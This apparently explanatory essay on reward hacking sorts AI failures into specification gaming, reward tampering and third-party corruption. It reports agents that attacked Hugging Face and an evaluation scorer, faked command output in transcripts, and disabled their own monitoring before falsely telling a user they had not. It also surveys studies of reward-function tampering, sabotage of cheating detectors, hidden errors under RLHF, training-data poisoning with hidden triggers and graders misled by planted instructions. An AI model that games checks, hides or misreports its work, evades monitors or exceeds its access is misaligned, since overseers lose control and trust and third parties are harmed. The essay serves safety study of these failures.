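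Reading how an evaluation is scored isn't tampering, because it changes neither the reward rule nor its inputs. Some agents, for example, left behind scripts that would report to the message board when the scorer ran. An agent can use what it learns to game the scorer, to tamper with it, or to do neither.

*Changing the evaluation.* Agents also tried to replace target programs with versions that were easier to break into. OpenAI found that one substitute had reached a place where the evaluation system could have fetched it, but found no evidence that anything ran it. If it had run, the agent could have captured a flag from a program it had weakened itself. This was attempted input tampering, because that success would disappear if the original target were restored, and a harmless agent would not have planted a substitute.

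When many agents share a system, applying the baseline test to one agent may not be enough. Suppose another agent had unknowingly received the substitute. A baseline agent in its place would have received it too, so the test would correctly show that the corruption came from outside that agent, but not which agent planted it. To find out whether the corruption came from within the group, investigators would have to replace every agent in the group with a baseline.

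The break-in at Hugging Face harmed a third party, but by itself it was neither specification gaming nor tampering, because the company's servers did not calculate the agents' scores or supply the data for them. Some agents hoped that the servers might host the evaluation's target programs, but those that looked for a connection found none. Calling the break-in gaming or tampering because the agents also wanted a better score would hide the harm to Hugging Face, which mattered most to the company.

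The two investigations disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, and calls this reward hacking. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. It used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Interest in the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions was the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

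The disagreement matters in practice because keeping solutions out of reach would deter agents that attack to copy them, but not agents that attack to learn how to fool the scorer.

### What an evaluation shows about training

An evaluation normally measures a model without updating it, so the agents would have received no reward for passing. Their behaviour is only indirect evidence of what was rewarded in training. It could reflect a habit that was rewarded there, or a general persistence that happened to lead to cheating when a task was impossible.

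OpenAI looked for more direct evidence in its training records. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into where the library was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the machine's clock and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

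Step 1 would classify the copied library as specification gaming. The program that compared the two libraries worked correctly, and a perfect copy matches. The agent broke a security boundary to get the copy, but it did not change how the score was calculated. A better objective and a better barrier would both have helped, which is a reason to record how an agent got its answer as well as the answer itself.

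### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI disclosed two further cases in October 2026, in which agents doing ordinary coding work weakened systems that monitor for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair on October 3. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On October 6, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed monitoring while moving a program, to match a reference version. That agent had then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

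The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the models were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with its monitoring switched off.

The agents undoubtedly made these changes, but whether the changes count as tampering depends on whether the monitors were part of the reward process. If an alert would have lowered the agent's score or changed its later training, switching off the alert protected the reward. If the alerts only went to the security team, the agents weakened human oversight but left the reward process alone. Neither news report gives enough detail to tell which was the case.

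OpenAI has also not determined whether the agents followed their instructions too literally or tend to evade monitoring, and says it has no "satisfying explanation". Researchers might be able to distinguish these possibilities by giving the same model the same coding job with a reference version that includes monitoring. An agent that was copying too literally should keep the monitor, while one that tends to evade monitoring might find another reason to remove it. The false denial is harder to explain as obedience, although agents also misreport their work by mistake.

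### Measuring corruption and finding its cause

Investigators can sometimes measure corruption exactly and still not know what caused it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that in REALab, the gap between the feedback written and the feedback read does not show whether an agent moved the blocks on purpose or let them drift. The two-step test has the same difficulty. Suppose a robot's camera gradually gets dirty. The baseline robot wipes its lens every evening, but the robot under investigation never does. The corruption disappears when the baseline robot takes over, so the test attributes the corruption to the robot under investigation, even though that robot did nothing to its camera. A baseline that never wiped the lens would give the opposite result. Investigators therefore have to decide first whether looking after the camera was part of the robot's job.

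Outside a simulator, the gap can also be impossible to measure. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. They define the true reward by the preferences the user would ideally have had before the assistant influenced them. No log records these preferences, and the user's ratings would look the same whether the assistant had become more helpful or had made the user easier to please.

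Even complete logs can be consistent with more than one cause, as the mirror-world proof shows for corrupt rewards. In practice, logs may also contain false output. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident and found at least 96 in which agents had replaced a command's real output with a fake one. In one, a command that should have paused and printed "REAL" immediately returned a different word. All the fakes that METR noticed were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it warns that subtler ones would have been harder to detect. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's account, unless the two refer to different records.

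The transcripts were also far too long for the investigators to read in six days, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One described a malicious code change without making clear that its author had disguised it as a routine diagnostic. METR tried to check their work by hand but expects some errors remain.

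### How far detectors can help

A detector can pick out runs for closer review. The small detector that Belenky and colleagues trained on coding-agent records caught 83 per cent of exploits in a test set of 690 runs, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest runs. A language-model judge caught 71 per cent at the same false-alarm rate and cost roughly ten thousand times as much per verdict. The test tasks did not appear in the detector's training data. But the agents in the positive examples had all been told to cheat, and a model that cheats unprompted may leave different traces.

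These figures can mislead, because the reliability of each flag also depends on how common exploits are. Suppose a company screens 10,000 runs and 1 per cent contain an exploit. The detector would catch 83 of the 100 exploits and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. If 30 per cent of runs contained an exploit, nearly nine flags in ten would be correct. Designers therefore need to know roughly how common exploits are before they penalise agents automatically.

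The detector also depends on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning from the test runs, it caught only 9 per cent of exploits. Their other detector, trained on actions alone, caught 23 per cent. It worked best when agents inspected the program that checked their work, and it tended to miss exploits that began with ordinary file browsing. But an agent can inspect a checker without changing it, and the training labels record only whether an exploit earned the reward, so a flag doesn't show whether the agent gamed the test or tampered with it.

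Detectors for hijacked agents also work better in some cases than others. The simple classifier that Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested missed most agents that briefly served the attacker and then returned to the user's task. An investigator therefore can't rule out a hijacking just because the agent finished the user's task.

A monitor that judges each action separately may also miss a trick that takes many steps. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, rebuilt the safety system around monitoring the whole run, and turned the incidents into new tests.

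### The records investigators need

For the first step of the test, investigators need the intended settings and an independent record of what happened. For a car, the record could come from a wheel sensor or a street camera that does not depend on GPS. For a coding agent, it could be a clean copy of the tests and the finished program.

Investigators also need a log of every change to the reward process, showing who had permission to write to each file and who wrote to it. The agents being investigated must not be able to edit this log. The names agents give themselves are not enough to identify who made a change. During the July incident, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, which is much stronger evidence than a name.

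A replay has to reproduce the agent's original instructions and operating conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. The agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. An investigator who reran an agent with the customer instructions and software, and with little room to reason, might see nothing wrong and conclude that an outsider had caused the incident.

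Sometimes nobody can rerun the agent. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that led the July attack, so METR could not query it. The precaution is sensible with a dangerous model, but it rules out experiments on what the agents intended, such as the test by Ward and colleagues. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including how the agents' motives arose in training.

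### How far to trust stated reasoning

In July, the agents' written reasoning was unusually frank. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. METR found that agents who wanted to falsify their transcripts showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning.

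An agent can be frank in its reasoning and still be wrong about the facts. The agents planned around a transcript check that did not exist. Someone who read only their reasoning would have a good idea of what they were trying to do but would misunderstand how the scorer worked.

Newer models may also write down less. The Stack reported that OpenAI found less incriminating information about misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, which is often shorter, leaves out evidence that a monitor needs, and is empty more often. In a safety overview of the model, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, although mostly in tests that instructed them to try. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

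An admission in an agent's reasoning is therefore much better evidence than the absence of one. If an agent writes that it is changing a test to pass, investigators have good reason to suspect tampering and can check the write log, but they still have to check when the agent writes nothing. The agent that removed its monitoring in October had considered whether to keep the safeguard, and then told the user that it had done so.

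## Where do the three categories run together?

To classify a failure, an investigator has to know where the reward process ends, who counts as the agent and what the designer meant the score to track. In some cases at least one of these is open to dispute. Some disputes are only about names, but for others the answer determines which remedy will work.

### A picture in front of the camera

Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming", in which the agent fools the reward function with false input. On this view, entering a state that the designer overvalued is another variety. Kumar and colleagues say that tampering is "tricky to define precisely" even when intuitions about particular cases are clear.

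The diamond-collecting agent could tape a picture of a diamond to its lens, stand a poster in the goal area, or push a glass replica there. The tape looks like tampering. The replica looks like gaming, because the camera correctly shows an object that is there and the reward program can't distinguish glass from diamond. The poster is somewhere in between. The camera works properly in all three cases. They are all tampering if the designer counts the camera's view as part of the measuring system. If the system starts where the image enters the reward program, they are all ways of gaming a rule that rewards pictures of diamonds.

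The difference matters more to a designer who relies on barriers than to one who removes the incentive. A sealed housing would keep pictures off the lens but would not stop the poster or the replica, and a program that recognises glass would not help if the lens were covered. If the reward is based on a correct reading of the agent's beliefs, the agent gains nothing in any of the three cases, because it knows that it has not delivered a diamond.

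Dharna and colleagues mention a real case in which an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. If the hallucinations were a normal feature of the game, the agent changed no code and broke no rule. But it did change what appeared on the screen, so whether it tampered depends on whether the task's designers regarded the screen as a measuring instrument or as part of the world.

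Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, avoid the dispute by placing all such behaviour on one scale with four ascending levels. At the first level, a model exploits surface features that raise its score, such as length or flattery. At the second, it fakes or skips the reasoning that should lead to its answer. At the third, it manipulates the judge, and at the fourth, it alters tests, logs or camera views. The scale is useful for studying how a model's behaviour escalates, but less so for choosing a remedy, because correcting a reward model's preference for long answers would not stop a model from rewriting its tests. It also leaves out third parties, since every level describes something the trained model does.

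### An agent that seeks out someone else's corruption

Suppose a thief leaves a transmitter running beside a warehouse, and it signals to every passing car that the car has reached its destination. A car that is still learning passes by chance, receives the reward for arriving, and starts returning on purpose to receive the thief's false signal.

The result of replacing the car with a harmless baseline driver depends on where the replay starts. A driver who starts beside the warehouse receives the same false position, which suggests the thief is responsible, but one who starts at the depot never goes near the warehouse, which suggests the car is responsible.

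This case needs both remedies. Removing the transmitter ends this incident, and removing the car's incentive stops it from looking for another. Belief-based rewards fail when an outsider deceives the agent, but they could work here if the car knows the signal is false. A car that believes the signal would still earn the reward.

Work on *Goodhart's law* covers similar ground. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. They call the person who acts on the measure the regulator:

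- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors.
- *Extremal*: the measure tracked the goal in ordinary conditions but fails at extreme values.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals breaks the link.

The same act can belong to different classes. When a teacher changes students' grades, the grades become useless for measuring learning. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as causal if the teacher is the regulator, and as adversarial if someone else is using the grades as a measure.

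Their adversarial class also contains two situations. In a "cobra effect", the regulator creates the incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the story, the count of dead cobras was accurate, so the cobra effect resembles specification gaming. In "adversarial misalignment", the other party already has a goal and takes advantage of the regulator's measure without any incentive from the regulator.

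In their model of the second situation, an outsider can do this without falsifying anything. The regulator's measure is the goal plus an error, *M* = *G* + *X*. The outsider has a separate goal, *H*, and puts forward options for which *H* × *X* is high.

For example, suppose a shop promotes products according to their ratings, and a supplier wants it to promote products that contain his parts. Half the products contain his parts and half contain a rival's, and in each group half are overrated and half are underrated. The supplier recommends the overrated products with his parts and the underrated products with the rival's. He looks impartial because only half of his recommendations contain his parts. But the shop then promotes the recommended products with the highest ratings, which are mostly overrated and therefore mostly contain his parts.

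The shop would have had every rating in this example anyway, so the example isn't third-party corruption as defined here. Checking who wrote each rating would not help. The shop needs a more accurate measure of quality, which is a remedy for a flawed objective, even though an outsider caused the harm.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial class is far broader than the other three and suggests dividing it further. Manheim (2018) later listed five failures that involve several parties in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. One, "input spoofing and filtering", is close to third-party corruption. Another covers taking over a system's goal or hacking it directly.

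### Text written for the grader

Language models now grade much of the work that other models produce, and the agent being graded writes most of what the grader reads. A coding agent might add a comment to its program telling the grader to award full marks. The agent's designers would see this as an agent interfering with its own reward, while whoever runs the grader would see it as a prompt injection by an outsider.

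*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left deliberate manipulation of this kind out of its predictions because the models it studied were too weak to attempt it. It warned that its results might stop holding once models became capable of it. By July 2026, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were replacing real command output with fake output in transcripts they expected a scorer to read.

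An agent can influence a grader in several ways, which need different defences. If it writes longer and more deferential answers because the grader scores them higher, the grader's standard is flawed and the designers have to correct it. If the agent falsely reports that all tests passed, the grader needs to run the tests. If the agent plants an instruction for the grader, defences against prompt injection can help.

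Those defences should be easier to apply to a grader than to an assistant. An assistant reading a web page has to work out which instructions are legitimate, but a grader can refuse every instruction in a submission because the agent wrote all of it. The grader still has to judge the submission, so it can't discard it.

A model in training is also a more persistent attacker than most outsiders. It may submit many thousands of answers, and training on the rewards reinforces the wording that worked. Tests with fixed attacks would therefore be a poor measure of how well a grader will resist manipulation. Decoupled approval would not solve the problem, because the manipulative text is part of the answer the grader is asked about and raises only that answer's score.

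### When people see only part of the work

An agent can also mislead human raters through what it lets them see. In an early case, people judged a simulated robot hand from a camera image, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The camera was working, the raters were honest, and the hand had only moved, as it was supposed to.

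In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied how training on human ratings (RLHF) can produce this behaviour. In their main example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the user can't tell whether the agent never tried or failed and hid the error. Unless the user is suspicious enough of such a log, training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

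Let *J* be the true value of a policy and *J*obs the value it appears to have to someone who sees only the observations. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything, so with enough data it favours the policy with the highest *J*obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this policy can be worse than the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater overestimates the agent's work by more on average, and *J*obs is higher.
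- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the agent's work by less on average, but *J* is lower because the agent has spent too much on making its work visible.

They prove that if the state determines the rater's observation, and neither policy is best by the other's standard, the learned policy must show at least one of these. This follows because, for any policy, *J*obs − *J* equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Suppose the best policy is worth 5 and looks worth 4, while the learned policy is worth 3 and looks worth 6. The difference rises from −1 to 3, so the overestimate has grown, the underestimate has shrunk, or both.

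Overjustification can occur without concealment. In another of the paper's examples, an installer reports only errors, and the user takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read.

Hiding errors could count as gaming, because the agent uses an ordinary command and the user honestly rates what appears in the log. But it could also count as tampering. Kumar and colleagues count feedback as corrupt even when the only cause is that the user had biased information, so by their definition the agent has corrupted its feedback by misleading the user.

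Whatever we call this failure, protecting the log from later edits would not help, because the errors are never recorded in it. Lang and colleagues instead changed the learning algorithm to account for what the user could see. The modified method found the best policy in three of four small tests, while the standard method found it in none. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback based on that log can show how much the user minds the suppression. The method also requires a model of what the user believes after seeing each log, which the researchers could specify only because their user was simulated. They suggest adding some expensive ratings from people who see everything, or letting raters question the agent.

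OpenAI reported similar behaviour in deployed models in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's system card covers this under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The result fits what Lang and colleagues predict but doesn't confirm their explanation, since a model may leave something out of a report for reasons unrelated to human ratings. If the omissions did earn higher ratings, the instructions would reduce them without removing the incentive.

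### When hiding information helps

An assistant can also have good reasons to hide things. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study an assistant that shares its user's goals completely but has to learn what they are. They define an action as *interfering* with the user's observations if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but told the user more.

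In their example, a user asks an assistant for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics cards. Only some versions work with the user's other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send messages, but it can remove items from the list, so its best option is to remove every incompatible version. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds a third of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

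Each removal on its own interferes with the user's observations. But a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because everything left on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies for user and assistant that avoids it. If the assistant can send messages freely, it can also avoid individual actions that interfere. They note that people need time to read real messages and may misunderstand them.

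The same assistant would show errors that an agent trained by RLHF might hide. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it. The assistant therefore turns logging on, which lets the user run the experiment only after a success and gain 0.5 on average.

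Interference is harder to judge when an assistant does it to learn what its user prefers. To find out whether the user prefers one type of computer, for example, the assistant might take two similar machines, disguise one as the other type, and see which the user picks. That helps it choose well later, but the user has made a decision based on false information. If the two can communicate freely, the assistant can ask instead.

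The other motive is to simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. In one example, the better of two settings is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse is worth nothing. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues model a user who makes more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. For the parameter they use, that user averages about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The gain is small and depends on this model of human error.

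So an agent that removes lines from a screen isn't necessarily tampering. Banning all filtering would stop agents from hiding their errors, but also from removing versions that don't work. In the CUDA example, it would be better to let the assistant show the full list and mark the incompatible versions, so that no information is lost. Likewise, an assistant that failed to install something could give a short summary and attach the full error log.

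### An attack that outlasts the attacker

Poisoned training examples, like false rewards, can have effects that outlast the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a poisoning attack may depend on data the attacker never touched.

Researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 replies, all lists of numbers with no German. A second copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

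Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training on the poisoned lists alone tends to link German to the number task, because the name and the task always appear together. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation for the German.

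The effect isn't universal. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. But the effect also occurs outside number lists. In a simple image classifier, adding correctly labelled digits raised the success rate of a hidden trigger from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

While an attacker is supplying a model's training data, the failure is third-party corruption. After training, the model has an unwanted aim that persists without the attacker, so cutting off the attacker's access or checking the model's current observations won't help. An investigator who replaced the model with a harmless baseline would correctly find that the fault lies in the model, but wouldn't learn who put it there.

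Checking each dataset separately could also fail. Nothing in the poisoned lists looks suspicious, and a model trained on them alone passes the test. Designers would have to test a model trained on the full mixture, and they might still miss the behaviour if they didn't mention Michael in their tests.

### From gaming to tampering

One kind of failure can also lead to another within a single agent. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks it could exploit. At first it earned reward by agreeing with users' political views, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, without training it to change that code. The model changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered tests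 that might have revealed the change. A model that had not been trained on these tasks never changed the code in 100,000 trials.

The rate was about one in 730. The later stages of this artificial series already rewarded tampering with a checklist, so the final step to rewriting a reward function was smaller than a jump straight from flattery. Training the model not to exploit the early tasks made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

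A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used tasks from real training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. One method was to end the test program early with a code that signalled success. After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in ways that training had not rewarded. When asked to help write a detector for cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

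The documents are the main reason for caution, because they taught the model methods it might not have found on its own. The researchers also chose tasks that they knew were vulnerable. Ending the tests early already interferes with the scoring, so the experiment shows cheating in general spreading to sabotage rather than pure specification gaming turning into tampering. Wang and colleagues propose in their survey that a model which learns such shortcuts starts to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and can then apply the same approach elsewhere.

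If gaming does lead to tampering, correcting a flawed objective early in training might prevent the agent from learning to tamper. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that *inoculation prompting* helped. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in the task at hand, so that it wouldn't learn to see itself as misbehaving. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated on the tasks.

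Clarke and colleagues found a weakness in this remedy. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming that came with a prompt saying its only goal was to pass the grading script. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. When the gaming examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the gaming prompt rose to 15.7 per cent. The rate under the ordinary prompt stayed near its original level, so a test that used only that prompt would have missed the change. A similar prompt that the model had never seen also brought out some of the misaligned behaviour, which could be a problem for users who tell a coding agent just to make the tests pass.
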